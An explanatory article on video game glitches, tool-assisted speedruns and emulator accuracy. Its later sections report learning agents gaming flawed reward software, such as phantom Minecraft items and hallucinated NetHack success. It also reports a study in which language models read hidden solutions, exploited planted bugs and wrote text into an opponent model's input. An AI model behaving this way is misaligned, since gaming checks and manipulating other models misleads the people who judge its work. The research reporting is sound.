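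Under the long-jump formula, 25 jumps take a speed of −16 past 262,144 in magnitude in less than two seconds. Few places allow that many jumps, but Ukikipedia lists backward long jumps on a lift as one way to reach a parallel universe in several levels.

Other conversions in the code fail before Mario reaches the copies. While he walks, the game calculates how far he should lean by multiplying his speed by 16,384 and converting the result to a 32-bit integer. Once his speed reaches 131,072, half of what a jump between copies requires, the result no longer fits and the Nintendo 64 crashes. Players have to avoid the actions that trigger this calculation. They also have to keep the camera out of the copies, because it can cause the same crash. The game does not crash on the Wii Virtual Console, so some of these tricks work only there.

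Vertical copies behave differently because the game finds a floor using Mario's height converted to a 16-bit number, then compares that floor with his full, unconverted height. A comment in Super Mario 64 Source's *mario_step.c File Reference* notes the mismatch. Suppose Mario moves down so fast that he reaches a height of −65,000. The search converts this to 536 and finds the floor below that height, say at 0. Mario's full height is 65,000 units below that floor, so the game lifts him onto it. With this trick, called the overflow jump, players can send Mario downward and have him arrive on top of a floor elsewhere in the level.

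### Random numbers that players can steer

Games often need events that look random, such as an enemy's attacks. Most use a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns each number into the next. For example, a generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on, in the same order every time. If the generator runs once per frame and a cannon fires only on a 15, the cannon fires six frames after the start. A player who would reach the cannon after three frames can wait three more and always get the shot.

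Super Mario Bros. also computes a new value on every frame that affects how its enemies behave. In level 8-2, runners perform the flagpole glitch by bouncing off a Bullet Bill, a large slow missile, which must leave its cannon as early as possible. They set up this timing several minutes in advance by waiting on the title screen for a set time before starting the game.

Under the frame rules, the game changes levels only every 21 frames, so a runner who finishes a level a few frames late can often still enter the next one at the planned moment, with the planned random numbers. In games without such a rule, a delay of one frame can change everything after it, which makes luck harder to reproduce by hand. Some random number generators also advance whenever the game uses a number, so an extra jump or a destroyed enemy can change what happens later. A player with an emulator can try these variations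 one after another and keep the luckiest.

Players call this luck manipulation. It is usually an unplanned use rather than a glitch, since the random number generator works exactly as its programmers wrote it. They only needed numbers that looked unpredictable to somebody playing normally.

### Data left over from something else

Older consoles had little memory, so their games used the same memory location for several purposes, which worked only if each piece of code found the right value there. In Super Mario Bros., one value decides where pipes and vines lead, and it changes as the player moves through a level. In level 4-2, a vine leads to a warp zone, a room whose pipes let the player skip whole worlds. A pipe soon after the vine is supposed to lead somewhere else.

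The game updates the destination according to how far the screen has scrolled, not when Mario arrives at the pipe. This makes no difference in normal play, because Mario stays at about the same place on the screen as he runs. But when he bumps into an object while travelling backward, the game shifts him forward on the screen. Once runners have gained 20 pixels this way, Mario can enter the pipe before the destination changes, and the pipe takes him to the warp zone. This trick, which runners call a wrong warp, saves about five seconds by skipping the slow climb up the vine.

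TASVideos' *Speed & Pixel Position Mechanics* documents a glitch caused by leftover data in another side-scrolling Mario game. The game uses one shared byte to store the type of block beneath each enemy or item. If Mario has just hit that block from below, the byte holds a special value, and an enemy standing there dies or flips over. The code for some enemies reads the byte without setting it first, so it uses the value left by the previous enemy. Mario can therefore hit a block under one enemy and also defeat another that is flying far away.

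A wrong warp in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time (1998) takes the player from the first dungeon, inside the Great Deku Tree, to the collapse of the villain's castle just before the final battle. After the first boss, a column of blue light carries the player out of the dungeon and starts a story scene. The game decides what to load by adding an offset for the scene to an entrance number and looking up the sum in a table. If the player leaves through the boss room's door while the light is taking effect, the game adds the light's scene offset to the door's entrance number. The designers made no entry for that combination, so the sum points further along the table, to an entry that belongs to the castle.

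### From a bad index to the player's own program

In all these glitches, the console still runs only the code that came with the game, but in a glitch called arbitrary code execution, the player makes it run other instructions. This is possible because memory stores both instructions and data as bytes. A byte can represent a position on the screen or part of a program, and the processor runs whatever it finds at the address it has reached.

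Many such glitches begin with a faulty index, a number that selects an entry in a table. A player known as -7 describes a mild case in Super Mario Bros. The game stores the direction Mario faces as 1 or 2. When he is on a vine, the game uses this number to look up how far from the vine to place him. If the player presses left and right together, which an unmodified controller does not allow, the number becomes 0. The game then reads a byte from outside the table as the distance and moves Mario to the wrong place.

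A table of code addresses is far more dangerous. In Super Mario World, moving objects are called sprites, and each type has a number. On every frame, the game uses that number to look up the address of the code for that type and jumps there. It uses similar numbers to choose what a sprite does next. According to TASVideos, the game has no handling for values outside the expected range, so it runs whatever is at the address it looks up.

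Masterjun (2013), in *Submission #3957*, explains a TAS that uses this to finish the game in 1 minute 40 seconds. Mario rides Yoshi, a dinosaur that picks things up with its tongue. By making Yoshi hold one object and lick another just as an enemy hits Mario, the player can put the game's flying question-mark block into a stunned state that it should never enter. The block then produces a sprite of type 250, a number the game never uses. The game looks up its code anyway, gets a meaningless address, and sends the processor to location 0322. (Addresses and machine instructions are in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from 0 to F.)

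The bytes at 0322 belong to a list that the game uses to draw sprites. Each entry has four bytes: the horizontal position, the vertical position, the picture number, and the picture's properties. The player controls the first two by moving objects. Masterjun wanted the processor to read 4C 18 42, which means "continue at address 4218", with the two halves of the address in reverse order. As a list entry, these bytes describe an object 76 pixels across and 24 pixels down that uses picture number 66. The P-Switch, a button that Mario can carry, uses that picture, so if the player puts it there, its entry in the list becomes the instruction.

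Locations 4218 to 421F hold the state of the buttons on four controllers, with two bytes per controller and one bit per button. When the player holds B, Select, Up and Right on the first controller, one of its bytes is 10101001 in binary, or A9. The processor executes A9 as an instruction to load the next byte, so from here on the player writes the program by pressing buttons.

Arranging the objects takes most of the 100 seconds. The processor starts at 0322 and runs the bytes leading up to the P-Switch's entry, so these bytes also have to form harmless instructions. The position of an extra-life mushroom forms an instruction that skips part of the list. A Chuck, a large enemy whose picture takes up five entries, leaves suitable bytes in another part.

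The P-Switch must also be in a higher-numbered sprite slot than the faulty sprite. On each frame, the game clears all vertical positions and fills them in again from the highest slot down, so from a lower slot the P-Switch's position would not be filled in in time. Masterjun puts the faulty sprite in slot 1 and the P-Switch in slot 2. A new sprite always takes the highest free slot, so the run first fills the upper slots with five Yoshis, which, unlike most sprites, stay in memory when they leave the screen.

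The program changes two values in memory and returns, and the game then shows the credits. The plain version needs 11 bytes, but the four controllers supply only eight at a time, so Masterjun spreads the program over the last four frames of input. The table leaves out the instructions that make the processor wait for new button presses and jump back to the start of the controller bytes.

| Frame | Bytes | Effect |
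|---|---|---|
| 1 | A9 18 | loads the number 24 |
| 2 | 8D 00 01 | stores it at 0100, which holds the game's current mode |
| 3 | A9 08 | loads the number 8 |
| 4 | 8D C6 13 60 | stores it at 13C6 and returns to the game |

In the finished run, the processor enters at 4219 instead of 4218, one byte into the controller data, where the first A9 is. The waiting was the hardest part to get right. A real Super Nintendo takes time at the start of a frame to update the button bytes, and a processor that reads them too early gets a mixture of old and new. Masterjun added a second wait and chose button presses that still made usable instructions when the console mixed old and new bytes. The emulator Snes9x did not have this delay, so the job would have been easy there. An earlier run by the player antaasas also jumped to the controller data, but according to Masterjun it relied on an emulator bug,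 whereas the new one works on a console.

When players first described a way to jump to this game's credits, one of them wrote on TASVideos that the odds were about one in a billion. That may be a fair guess for someone who triggers the fault without controlling the contents of memory. Because the game is deterministic, a player who controls those contents can reach the credits every time.

A player who can supply instructions through the controllers can do much more than skip to the end of the game. Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4156*, used the same setup to program new content into Super Mario World during a live charity event. A device sent inputs to the console as eight controllers. The program read two bytes from each controller three times per frame, so it received 48 bytes of new program or data every frame.

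IgorOliveira66X (2026) went further in *Submission #10588*, a run of 2 hours 42 minutes. The game runs a routine on every frame, and 504 unused bytes follow that routine. With Masterjun's setup, the player removed the instruction that ends the routine and wrote 335 bytes of new code after it, so the console ran the new code on every frame too. The new code gave Mario a new name and new colours and turned the second controller's buttons into commands for invincibility, extra jumps and any item in the game. Later, the player also replaced the game's main loop.

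Players are still finding new ways to take control of the game. *User Files for Super Mario World* (oddboo, 2026) shows one that starts from a different faulty index, in the code for Yoshi's mouth. It takes control after about 40 seconds, less than half the time Masterjun needed to reach the credits.

### A tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

An evolutionary algorithm found a comparable fault without the detailed memory maps that the Super Mario World players had. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 contest among students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on a board with no edges. One program evolved to place moves extremely far from the rest of the game. It won many matches because its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they enlarged their stored boards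 to include the distant moves.

Suppose an opponent stored the board as a rectangle containing every move so far, with one byte per square. A move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would require ten billion bytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. The rules allowed such a move, and the opposing programs accepted coordinates of any size. Super Mario 64 similarly set no limit on backward speed at the start of a long jump. Evolution favoured the distant moves because they won, as it had favoured twitching in Sims's swimmers.

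## Tool-assisted search on emulators and playback on real consoles

Taking over Super Mario World through its controller ports requires exact button presses on individual frames, which nobody can produce reliably by hand. Players build such runs on emulators, where they pause the game, choose the buttons for the next frame, advance one frame and look at the result. Before a difficult passage they create a save state, which includes the emulated machine's memory and processor state. If the passage goes badly, they load it and replace the inputs that followed, and the emulator adds one to its rerecording count. Anyone with the same game and emulator can replay the finished run.

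### Search with exact resets

Suppose a run contains ten tricks and a player succeeds at each half the time. A live player who restarts after every failure completes the run once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. With a save state before each trick, the player needs an average of two tries per trick, or 20 in all. In general, n tricks with a success rate of p take 1/pⁿ attempts live and n/p tries with save states, so the advantage grows exponentially with the number of tricks.

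Exact resets also let players compare two ideas fairly. A live player never meets quite the same situation twice, so a faster attempt may just be luckier. On an emulator, a player can try both ideas from the same save state, so any difference in the result comes from the inputs. A script can also do this. One published on TASVideos stores save states in variables, tries two ways through a menu, and keeps the state that took fewer frames to reach.

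A TAS doesn't strictly require an emulator. A contributor to *Console De-Verified*, a TASVideos thread by the emulator developer Alyosha, points out that it needs only a deterministic game and a way to replay inputs, though save states save a great deal of time. Some players have therefore modified games to add these features. For Super Mario 64, the tool *Wafel* runs the game as a compiled library, so a short script can save a state, advance 1,500 frames, read the current level number from the game's variables, and restore the saved state.

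Players watch the game's memory as well as the screen, because the memory shows positions to a fraction of a pixel, hidden timers and the next random number. *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53* (eien86, 2021) explains that memory debuggers helped players discover ways to skip parts of three levels of that game. The skips at first needed frame-perfect input and the right random numbers, but players later developed versions that people can perform.

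*Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (Challenger, 2026) describes a run of 26,166 frames that took 62,095 rerecordings. The run skips 15 levels in the first minute. If the player quits to the menu on the last frame before the prince leaves a room, the game draws part of the next room from leftover data, and touching the resulting garbage can overwrite the level number. Another player posted a short tool-assisted speedrun of the glitch in 2014, and serious research into it began in 2018. Challenger had to study the glitch before building a full run, because a warp could crash the game or leave it stuck later on. To keep the game from getting stuck at the start of level 20, Challenger has the prince die as he touches the exit of level 17.

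### Exhaustive search by a program

Rerecording counts are a poor measure of automated search. TASVideos lists 172 rerecordings for eien86's DOS run, but a program called Jaffar explored 817,608,423,040 game states to produce the run's inputs.

Jaffar performs a breadth-first search. It starts from the opening state of a level, tries every possible input for one frame, and stores the resulting states. It then does the same from each of those states for the next frame. Because it processes every state at one frame before moving to the next, the first state it finds at the exit took the fewest possible frames to reach.

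There are far too many input sequences to try them all. With six choices per frame, the 243 frames of the first level would allow 6²⁴³ sequences, or about 10¹⁸⁹. Jaffar needed only 16.6 billion states for that level, partly because many sequences lead to the same state, which the search has to explore only once. The prince usually finishes a step or a climb before he responds to another button, and the final sequence for the level presses a button on only about 30 frames. eien86 also limited the search to the route players had already worked out, and ran it on a supercomputer.

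According to eien86, this brute force proved the first level's route optimal. The proof covers only what the search could reach, so a shortcut away from the established route could still be faster. The proof is also for SDLPop, the open-source version of the game that eien86 searched, rather than for the original. The inputs still finish the original game on an emulator.

For a later project, eien86 turned to Prince of Persia 2. It had no open-source DOS version, so eien86 searched another machine's version, in which movement seemed almost the same. After a search of 29 billion states and a finished run, the two versions turned out to differ. TASVideos mentions a skip through wide walls that works in the DOS game but not in the other version.

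### A target for human players

Kotzer (2026) reported in *Mario-Dressed Speedrunner Breaks World Super Mario Bros. Record On Halloween Stream* that Niftski finished Super Mario Bros. in 4:54.299 on October 31, 2026, beating a personal record from August by 0.033 seconds. The best tool-assisted run under the same rules takes 4:54.265, which is 0.034 seconds faster, or two frames at 60 frames a second.

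A TAS from 2011 is about 14 frames faster, at 4:54.032, but it presses left and right at the same time, which the rules for live runs forbid.

Several techniques in the human record first appeared in tool-assisted runs. Players long thought nobody could perform one version of the flagpole glitch in real time, until the glitch hunter sockfolder found a consistent method in 2016. In 2018 the TAS maker HappyLee proposed a faster wrong warp for level 4-2, which also seemed too hard for a person, but Niftski used it for a record in 2023. With it, a live player could match every frame rule the TAS reached and enter the last level at the same moment, so the only time left to save was in the last level.

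Players believe that 4:54.265 is perfect, but a TAS proves that a time is possible without ruling out a faster one. Maru370 set this time in 2019, beating the previous best tool-assisted run under these rules by one frame.

### Skips that worked only on the emulator

A tool-assisted time is also a misleading target if the run depends on an emulator fault. On TASVideos, eien86 describes such a case in the NES version of Prince of Persia. A successor to Jaffar searched the game at about 350,000 states per second on QuickNES, an emulator that trades some accuracy for speed. The resulting run finished the game in 44,599 frames, compared with 58,659 for the best earlier run.

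Many of the new tricks began with pressing Up and B together. B makes the prince take a careful step left or right, and the programmers seem to have overlooked that someone might press Up with it. When that happens, the game takes its next action from a place in memory that depends on the situation. Usually the game freezes or resets, but occasionally it ends the level. The search discarded the bad outcomes, so eien86 did not have to understand the fault to use it.

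Challenger tried the run on NESHawk, a slower and more accurate emulator, and the glitch crashed the game in the first level. Alyosha then compared NESHawk with QuickNES instruction by instruction. Their behavior matched until they reached an instruction with the hexadecimal code 72, which stops the processor of a real NES until someone resets it. QuickNES skipped that instruction.

After eien86 corrected QuickNES and repeated the search, the run took 55,293 frames. It saved 3,366 frames over the old run, down from 14,060 in the first version. The first level, which had been 3,145 frames faster than in the old run, was now two frames slower. Most of the remaining gain came from level 7, where the run saved 2,424 frames, and level 4, where it saved 717. In both levels, the search had found glitches in the game itself, which also work on NESHawk. The search could not distinguish these from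 glitches caused by QuickNES's errors, because both kinds brought the prince to the exit sooner.

Searching on NESHawk, the accurate emulator, from the start would have prevented the mistake, but even Alyosha's fastest version ran at only a tenth to a twentieth of the speed of QuickNES. Alyosha suggested searching short sections on QuickNES and checking each result on NESHawk.

Two emulators can agree and still both differ from the console. In *Console De-Verified*, Alyosha reports a run of the Game Boy game Daiku no Gen-san that matched cycle for cycle on two emulators. The character failed to finish the level on both, but the same inputs finished it every time on the console. Alyosha later confirmed with small test programs that both emulators had the same error in how they timed the drawing of moving objects.

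### How recorded inputs reach a console

To test a run on the original machine, players connect a replay device that sends the recorded inputs through the controller port. On the NES, the device usually sends the next recorded input whenever the console reads the controller. For Game Boy games, it times each input in processor cycles, because timing by frame is not precise enough.

The playback device gets no feedback from the game. If an enemy appears one step to the left of its recorded position, the device still sends the button presses that would have avoided it in the original position. This mismatch is called a desync, and it seldom corrects itself. One early difference can also change the random numbers for the rest of the run.

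Differences in initial memory are a common reason that a run works on an emulator but fails on a console. A console starts with more or less arbitrary values in memory, while an emulator fills it with fixed values so that every replay begins the same way. Most games overwrite these values before reading them, but some do not. The player DrD2k9 had a run of a game that uses this leftover memory to start its random number generator. Before each attempt on a console, DrD2k9 had to set the right values by running another cartridge and then swapping in the game. In a run of The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons, the hero crossed a pit on the emulator but fell into it on the console. Alyosha traced the difference to uninitialized memory and to save memory that the emulator had filled with the wrong value.

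Another cause is the problem Masterjun had to work around, a program reading the button bytes before the Super Nintendo has finished updating them. GhostSonic played back a 5,994-frame Super Mario World run that worked on bsnes, then regarded as the most accurate Super Nintendo emulator, but failed very near the end on the console. An emulator developer measured the update on real hardware. The buttons arrive one bit at a time, the first after 384 clock cycles and the last after 4,224, about a fifth of a millisecond. The emulator started and finished the update too early, so a program that read the buttons during the update received different values. The old inputs also failed on the emulator lsnes once it used the measured times, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. GhostSonic changed the last inputs so that the program no longer read the buttons during the update. The new version has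 the same number of frames and works on the emulator and the console.

Lag has a similar effect over a longer time. When a game cannot finish its work within one frame, it shows the old picture again and ignores the controller until the next frame. Alyosha's test of the Luigi run in Super Mario All-Stars failed all three times when a fish hit Luigi in level 3-2. On the emulator, the game had a lag frame there that did not occur on the console. The game sets a value in memory to zero when it finishes its work, and Alyosha found that the emulator interrupted the game just before that instruction. The Super Nintendo reads the controller automatically even during lag, so the recorded input list had one more entry than the console needed, and every later input arrived a frame late.

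Other desyncs come from differences between individual consoles. The Super Nintendo's sound chip has its own clock, and some games wait for the chip before they continue. Tom's Hardware's *SNES consoles appear to run faster with age* gives the intended rate as 32,000 Hz, while emulators use 32,040 Hz. When Alyosha raised the emulated chip's rate to 32,080 Hz, about an eighth of a percent higher, runs of Mega Man X and Super Punch-Out!! failed in the emulator as they had on the console. A run of Battletoads in Battlemaniacs always got through the first level on the console but got through the second only about half the time.

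404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reported in 2025 that Allan Cecil, who runs the TASBot project and posts as dwangoAC, believes these chips speed up as they age. A contributor to Alyosha's thread rejects this for lack of evidence. By that contributor's figures, the part that sets the clock could be off by up to half a percent, or 160 Hz, when new. Ordinary differences between parts could therefore cause these desyncs whether or not the chips speed up.

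A desync can also start in the playback equipment. In a Game Boy run of The Humans, the conversion from frames to cycles slightly mistimed some inputs, and a small change to the rounding made the run work. A failure on the console therefore shows that something in the chain is inaccurate, but not necessarily the emulator.

### Super Mario Kart and Pokémon Crystal

Alyosha's attempt to verify Super Mario Kart shows how hard it can be to find the fault. With fixed starting memory, the emulator's title screen began with two players selected, but the console's always began with one. A different memory setting solved this. Alyosha then recorded a run through all the cups, which worked on the console until a race at Vanilla Lake in the Star Cup.

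A new run of only the Star Cup failed at the same track, so errors carried over from earlier cups probably did not cause the failure. A time trial on the track, without opponents or items, worked. Alyosha concluded that the combination of ice, opponents and items probably exposes a timing error in the emulation of the cartridge's extra processor. Changing that processor's emulated speed from 7.6 MHz to 7 or 8 MHz had no effect, so a simple difference in clock speed is unlikely to be the cause. Alyosha reported the problem to an emulator's developers but did not find the exact cause.

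The player TiKevin83 eventually got a much longer run, of Pokémon Crystal, to work on original hardware. It lasts more than 600,000 frames, or nearly three hours. Bob published TiKevin83's account in *Tool Assisted Speedrun Using Game Boy Interface*. MrWint, who made the run, first had to add a better simulation of the cartridge's built-in clock to the emulator. In the first test, the clock in TiKevin83's cartridge drifted enough over 32 minutes to change the game's random numbers.

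At one point in the game, a character gives the player a Pokémon with random strengths, and the team used the strengths it had on the console to estimate how far the clock had drifted. MrWint added a correction to the TAS and rebuilt the run around the drift, and the run then worked for almost two hours. It still failed because the conversion for the replay device assumed that the game reads input at the start of each frame, which was wrong for one frame in the run. After the team corrected this and adjusted another timing offset, the run worked to the end.

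Luck also helped, because the cartridge's battery was dead and its save memory happened to contain the same values as the emulator's. The successful playback is strong evidence that the run uses no emulator fault, since a single serious emulation error would probably have ruined everything after it. But the inputs were corrected for this cartridge's clock, and another copy of Pokémon Crystal might need a different correction.

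### Whether the emulator or the console decides

TASVideos marks some published runs as console verified. Its members broadly agree that a glitch in such a run must not depend on an emulator bug. They disagree about whether a run qualifies if its tricks work on the console but its timing needs repair.

EZGames69's thread *Clarification on Console Verification flag requirements* starts with the case of Super Mario Advance 4. To make the tool-assisted inputs play back on a real console, EZGames69 and TiKevin83 added 10 frames at loading screens and removed about 500 frames in which the game creates its save file, because the time this takes varies between attempts. They did not change the gameplay inputs.

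Alyosha thinks this does not count because the mark belongs to a particular file and the emulator that produced it. In Alyosha's view, a standard conversion should be enough to make that file work on the console, and if someone has to add even one frame by hand, the emulator is wrong and its developers should fix it. Alyosha also considers loading times part of what a console does. Another member, Warp, argues that the site is wrong to treat the emulator version as the main one and the console version as an extra. Warp thinks the console version should be the main one and its time should be official.

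EZGames69 replies that verification should test the play, not the emulator. TASVideos does not accept a new run whose only improvement is shorter loading on a different emulator, because it considers the play to be the same. RetroEdit argues that it would be inconsistent to treat two files as the same run under that rule but as different runs when only one of them works on a console. Emulator files are also easier to check, because anyone, including the site's judges, can replay and study them, whereas few people own the equipment to test a console version.

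dwangoAC questions whether the console can serve as a single standard at all, since several unmodified Super Nintendos behave differently and some suit particular runs better than others. One Mario Kart 64 run uses exactly the same inputs on the emulator and the console, yet its length differs by seconds. dwangoAC therefore wants leniency about such differences and strict rules about recording them, including which console a run used and every change to the timing.

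The lenient test is adequate for deciding whether a glitch belongs to the game, because extra blank frames at a loading screen cannot make an emulator bug work as a skip on a real NES. Alyosha's test is better for measuring an emulator's accuracy, because a manual repair hides the error that the emulator's developers need to find. Samsara, a site administrator, allows blank frames to be added or removed, but considers it a different run if someone has to change a button press.

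## Learning agents that found glitches in games

Speedrunners look for glitches on purpose, and eien86's search program followed routes that players had already worked out. Learning agents usually start without such routes. Researchers train them to score well, and often discover a glitch only when they watch the trained agent play.

### Blinking platforms in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, a 1982 arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and moves on to the next round after changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary search from the 1970s, to train agents on the Atari version and seven other Atari games.

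The agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. It received the last few screens and chose a joystick movement. In each round of training, the program made 798 copies of the network, added small random changes to each, and let each copy play one game. It then took the 50 copies with the highest game scores and moved the network toward a weighted average of their changes:

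θ′ = θ + σ·(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the change made to the best copy, ε₂ the change made to the second best, and so on. The number σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w shrink with rank. The best copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight, whether it wins by ten points or by a million. One lucky game therefore has only a small effect, and a glitch usually has to raise scores in many rounds before the network uses it consistently.

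Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained six Q\*bert agents for ten hours on 400 processors, three with an evolution strategy and three with a related one from OpenAI. One agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not go on to the second round. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to almost a million points by the time limit. The other five agents averaged between 4,300 and about 16,700 points.

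The trick did not always work. The researchers tested the agent in 30 games that differed only in a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. Its average was 263,242 points with a spread of 433,050, which fits eight scores of nearly a million and 22 of a few thousand. A wait at the start can change the timing of later events, as it does on the title screen of Super Mario Bros., and the agent could evidently reach the glitch from only some of these starts.

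Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed the behaviour when they watched their agents play. They wrote that they did not know its cause, and they reported no fix. In *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, Knight quotes Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original. Davis said that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that the arcade version probably doesn't have it. He could say little about the Atari version, which other people had written. The agent played on an emulator, so the fault could be in the Atari game or in the emulation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe no test on a real console.

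Another of their Q\*bert agents instead found an unplanned use for mechanics that worked as designed, as in the lagoon circuit in CoastRunners. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it repeated the jump over and over.

### The returning key in Montezuma's Revenge

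Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, is much harder to learn by trial and error. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up again. An agent that acts at random gets a reward about once every half a million steps.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using one recording of good play. They made the recording much as players make a tool-assisted speedrun, rewinding the game to correct their mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts from there matched the recorded score, the program moved the starting point further back. This continued until the agent was playing the whole game.

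This greatly reduces the search needed. If a reward requires N correct choices in a row, each between two options, random play needs about 2^N attempts. An agent that learns the last choice first, then the one before it, needs a number of steps that grows with N². For 20 choices, this agent needs a few hundred steps, compared with about a million attempts for random play.

The agent's reward was the game score. After about 50 billion frames of training, it reached 74,500 points, more than the recording, mainly because it picked up extra diamonds. At one point it also took a different route because a key had reappeared after enough time had passed.

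Salimans and Chen call the key's return in Montezuma's Revenge "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", while the notes OpenAI published with the code describe the agent as using "a flaw in the emulator". A test on a real Atari could show which is right, but Salimans and Chen don't describe one, so this is not a confirmed case of a learning agent finding a glitch.

### Faults between the game and the training software

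To turn a game into a training environment, researchers add software that passes the agent's actions to the game, determines when the agent is in control, and assigns rewards. An agent can exploit a mistake in this software even when the game itself works correctly.

StarCraft II agents ran out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player did the fighting instead. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in the team's first experiments without intermediate rewards. The reward kept going up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win small battles. They discovered the built-in player's role only when they looked at the behaviour.

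StarCraft II worked correctly when it took over units that no longer received commands. The error was in the training software, which still credited the agents with the result. Leaving the area is also far easier to learn than winning a battle, because a unit only has to keep walking rather than coordinate its attacks with several other separately controlled units.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft through a mouse and keyboard at 20 frames per second. The software that awarded its reward did not distinguish real items from phantom ones. Making a crafting table, one of the first steps in the game, takes a proficient human player about 50 seconds and 970 consecutive actions, so an agent that acts at random has almost no chance of doing it.

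The researchers therefore began with human play. They recorded a small number of people playing, along with their key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer the player's actions from successive frames. They used this network to label a huge collection of online Minecraft videos, and trained the agent to imitate the players in them. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to harder goals such as a diamond.

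Minecraft players can choose what to craft from a recipe book. If a player clicks an item there and closes the inventory before the game fills in the crafting grid, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. This phantom item uses no materials and is useless. The reward software checked whether the item had appeared, so it rewarded the agent as if the item were real. The agent learned to collect phantom crafting tables, but without a real one it could not make even a wooden pickaxe. The researchers suspect that this was the main reason training got no further.

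The problem did not occur when reinforcement learning started from a different model, whose training had focused on the first few minutes of human games. Players spend those minutes gathering wood and making tables and simple tools. If a table and ten later items are each worth one point, an agent that never gets beyond the table earns the same from the phantom as from the real table, and the phantom is easier to get. But an agent that regularly makes the later items loses ten points by choosing the phantom. The second model probably reached the later items often enough to learn this, although the fault in the reward software was still there.

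### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that displays monsters and objects as text characters and describes events in short messages. One of its standard tests for learning agents rewards them only for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Until 2023, no agent had made real progress on this test without recordings of expert play.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave their agent a second source of reward. They showed pairs of NetHack messages to the language model Llama 2, asked which one suggested better progress, and trained a small network to turn these preferences into a number. "You kill the newt!" and "The door opens." scored high. On each step the agent received

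α₁ × (reward for the message) + α₂ × (reward for reaching the Oracle)

where the two α are fixed weights. A message that came up again in the same game earned only an eighth as much the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, which encouraged the agent to make new things happen.

The agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. When the researchers inspected its play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and immediately ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then approached another monster and, unlike usual, did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If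 the agent survived and the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the training software registered success.

Hallucination in NetHack worked as the game's designers intended. The mistake was in the software's test, which checked what appeared to be next to the agent instead of what was really there. The researchers changed the test to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Trained on this version, the agent went down and found the real Oracle, though less often.

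Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. They received no reward until their first success, and success, whether real or hallucinated, required a long series of correct actions. An agent that dies early in most games also has little chance of meeting a yellow mold, killing it and surviving what follows. The message reward taught Motif's agent to fight and stay alive. It may also have encouraged eating, since two of the highest-scoring messages are prompts to eat a corpse. Klissarov and colleagues think the added reward strengthened the agent's search, which exposed it to rarer parts of the game.

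On the Oracle task, Klissarov and colleagues tried several methods that rewarded agents only for novelty, and none made meaningful progress. Dharna and colleagues describe how a novelty reward can fail in Pokémon Red, where Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent soon left the first room but then stayed in the starting town beside animated water, flowers and a few walking people, because their movements kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference between screens.

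The language model only rated which messages looked promising and gave no instruction to hallucinate. When Klissarov and colleagues repeated the training with a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as intended. The shortcut was available in both cases, so greater ability made finding it possible but not certain.

### Language models with access to the code

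Motif's agent had no concept of a bug, but a language model that plays a game directly can read the game's source code, notice a mistake and explain how to exploit it. It may also recognize that the designer would object.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models take such opportunities. Earlier studies mostly looked through records of play and relied on people or another language model to decide what counted as cheating. Roth and colleagues planted the opportunities themselves, so that a program could detect their use. They took 21 text games from an existing collection, including the word-guessing game Wordle, and gave the models access to a simulated file system. A model could spend its turns playing the game or listing, reading and writing files.

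For some games, the file system contained a hidden solution or the game's source code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, it could contain the opponent's instructions or a file whose contents the software inserted into what the opponent read each turn. Every model played three games in a row in each environment and repeated this five times. The table gives the share of these three-game runs in which a model used the opportunity at least once.

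| Opportunity | What the program flags | Average of 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | reading the file | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Bug in the source code | using the bug in play | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | reading the file | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Text sent to the opponent | writing to the file | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

The bug was the only opportunity that all 12 models used. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it used the bug in 28 percent of runs. This may be partly because the source code was in plain view, while the solutions and instructions were hidden. A model may also treat reading a hidden solution as cheating, but treat any move the code accepts as part of the game.

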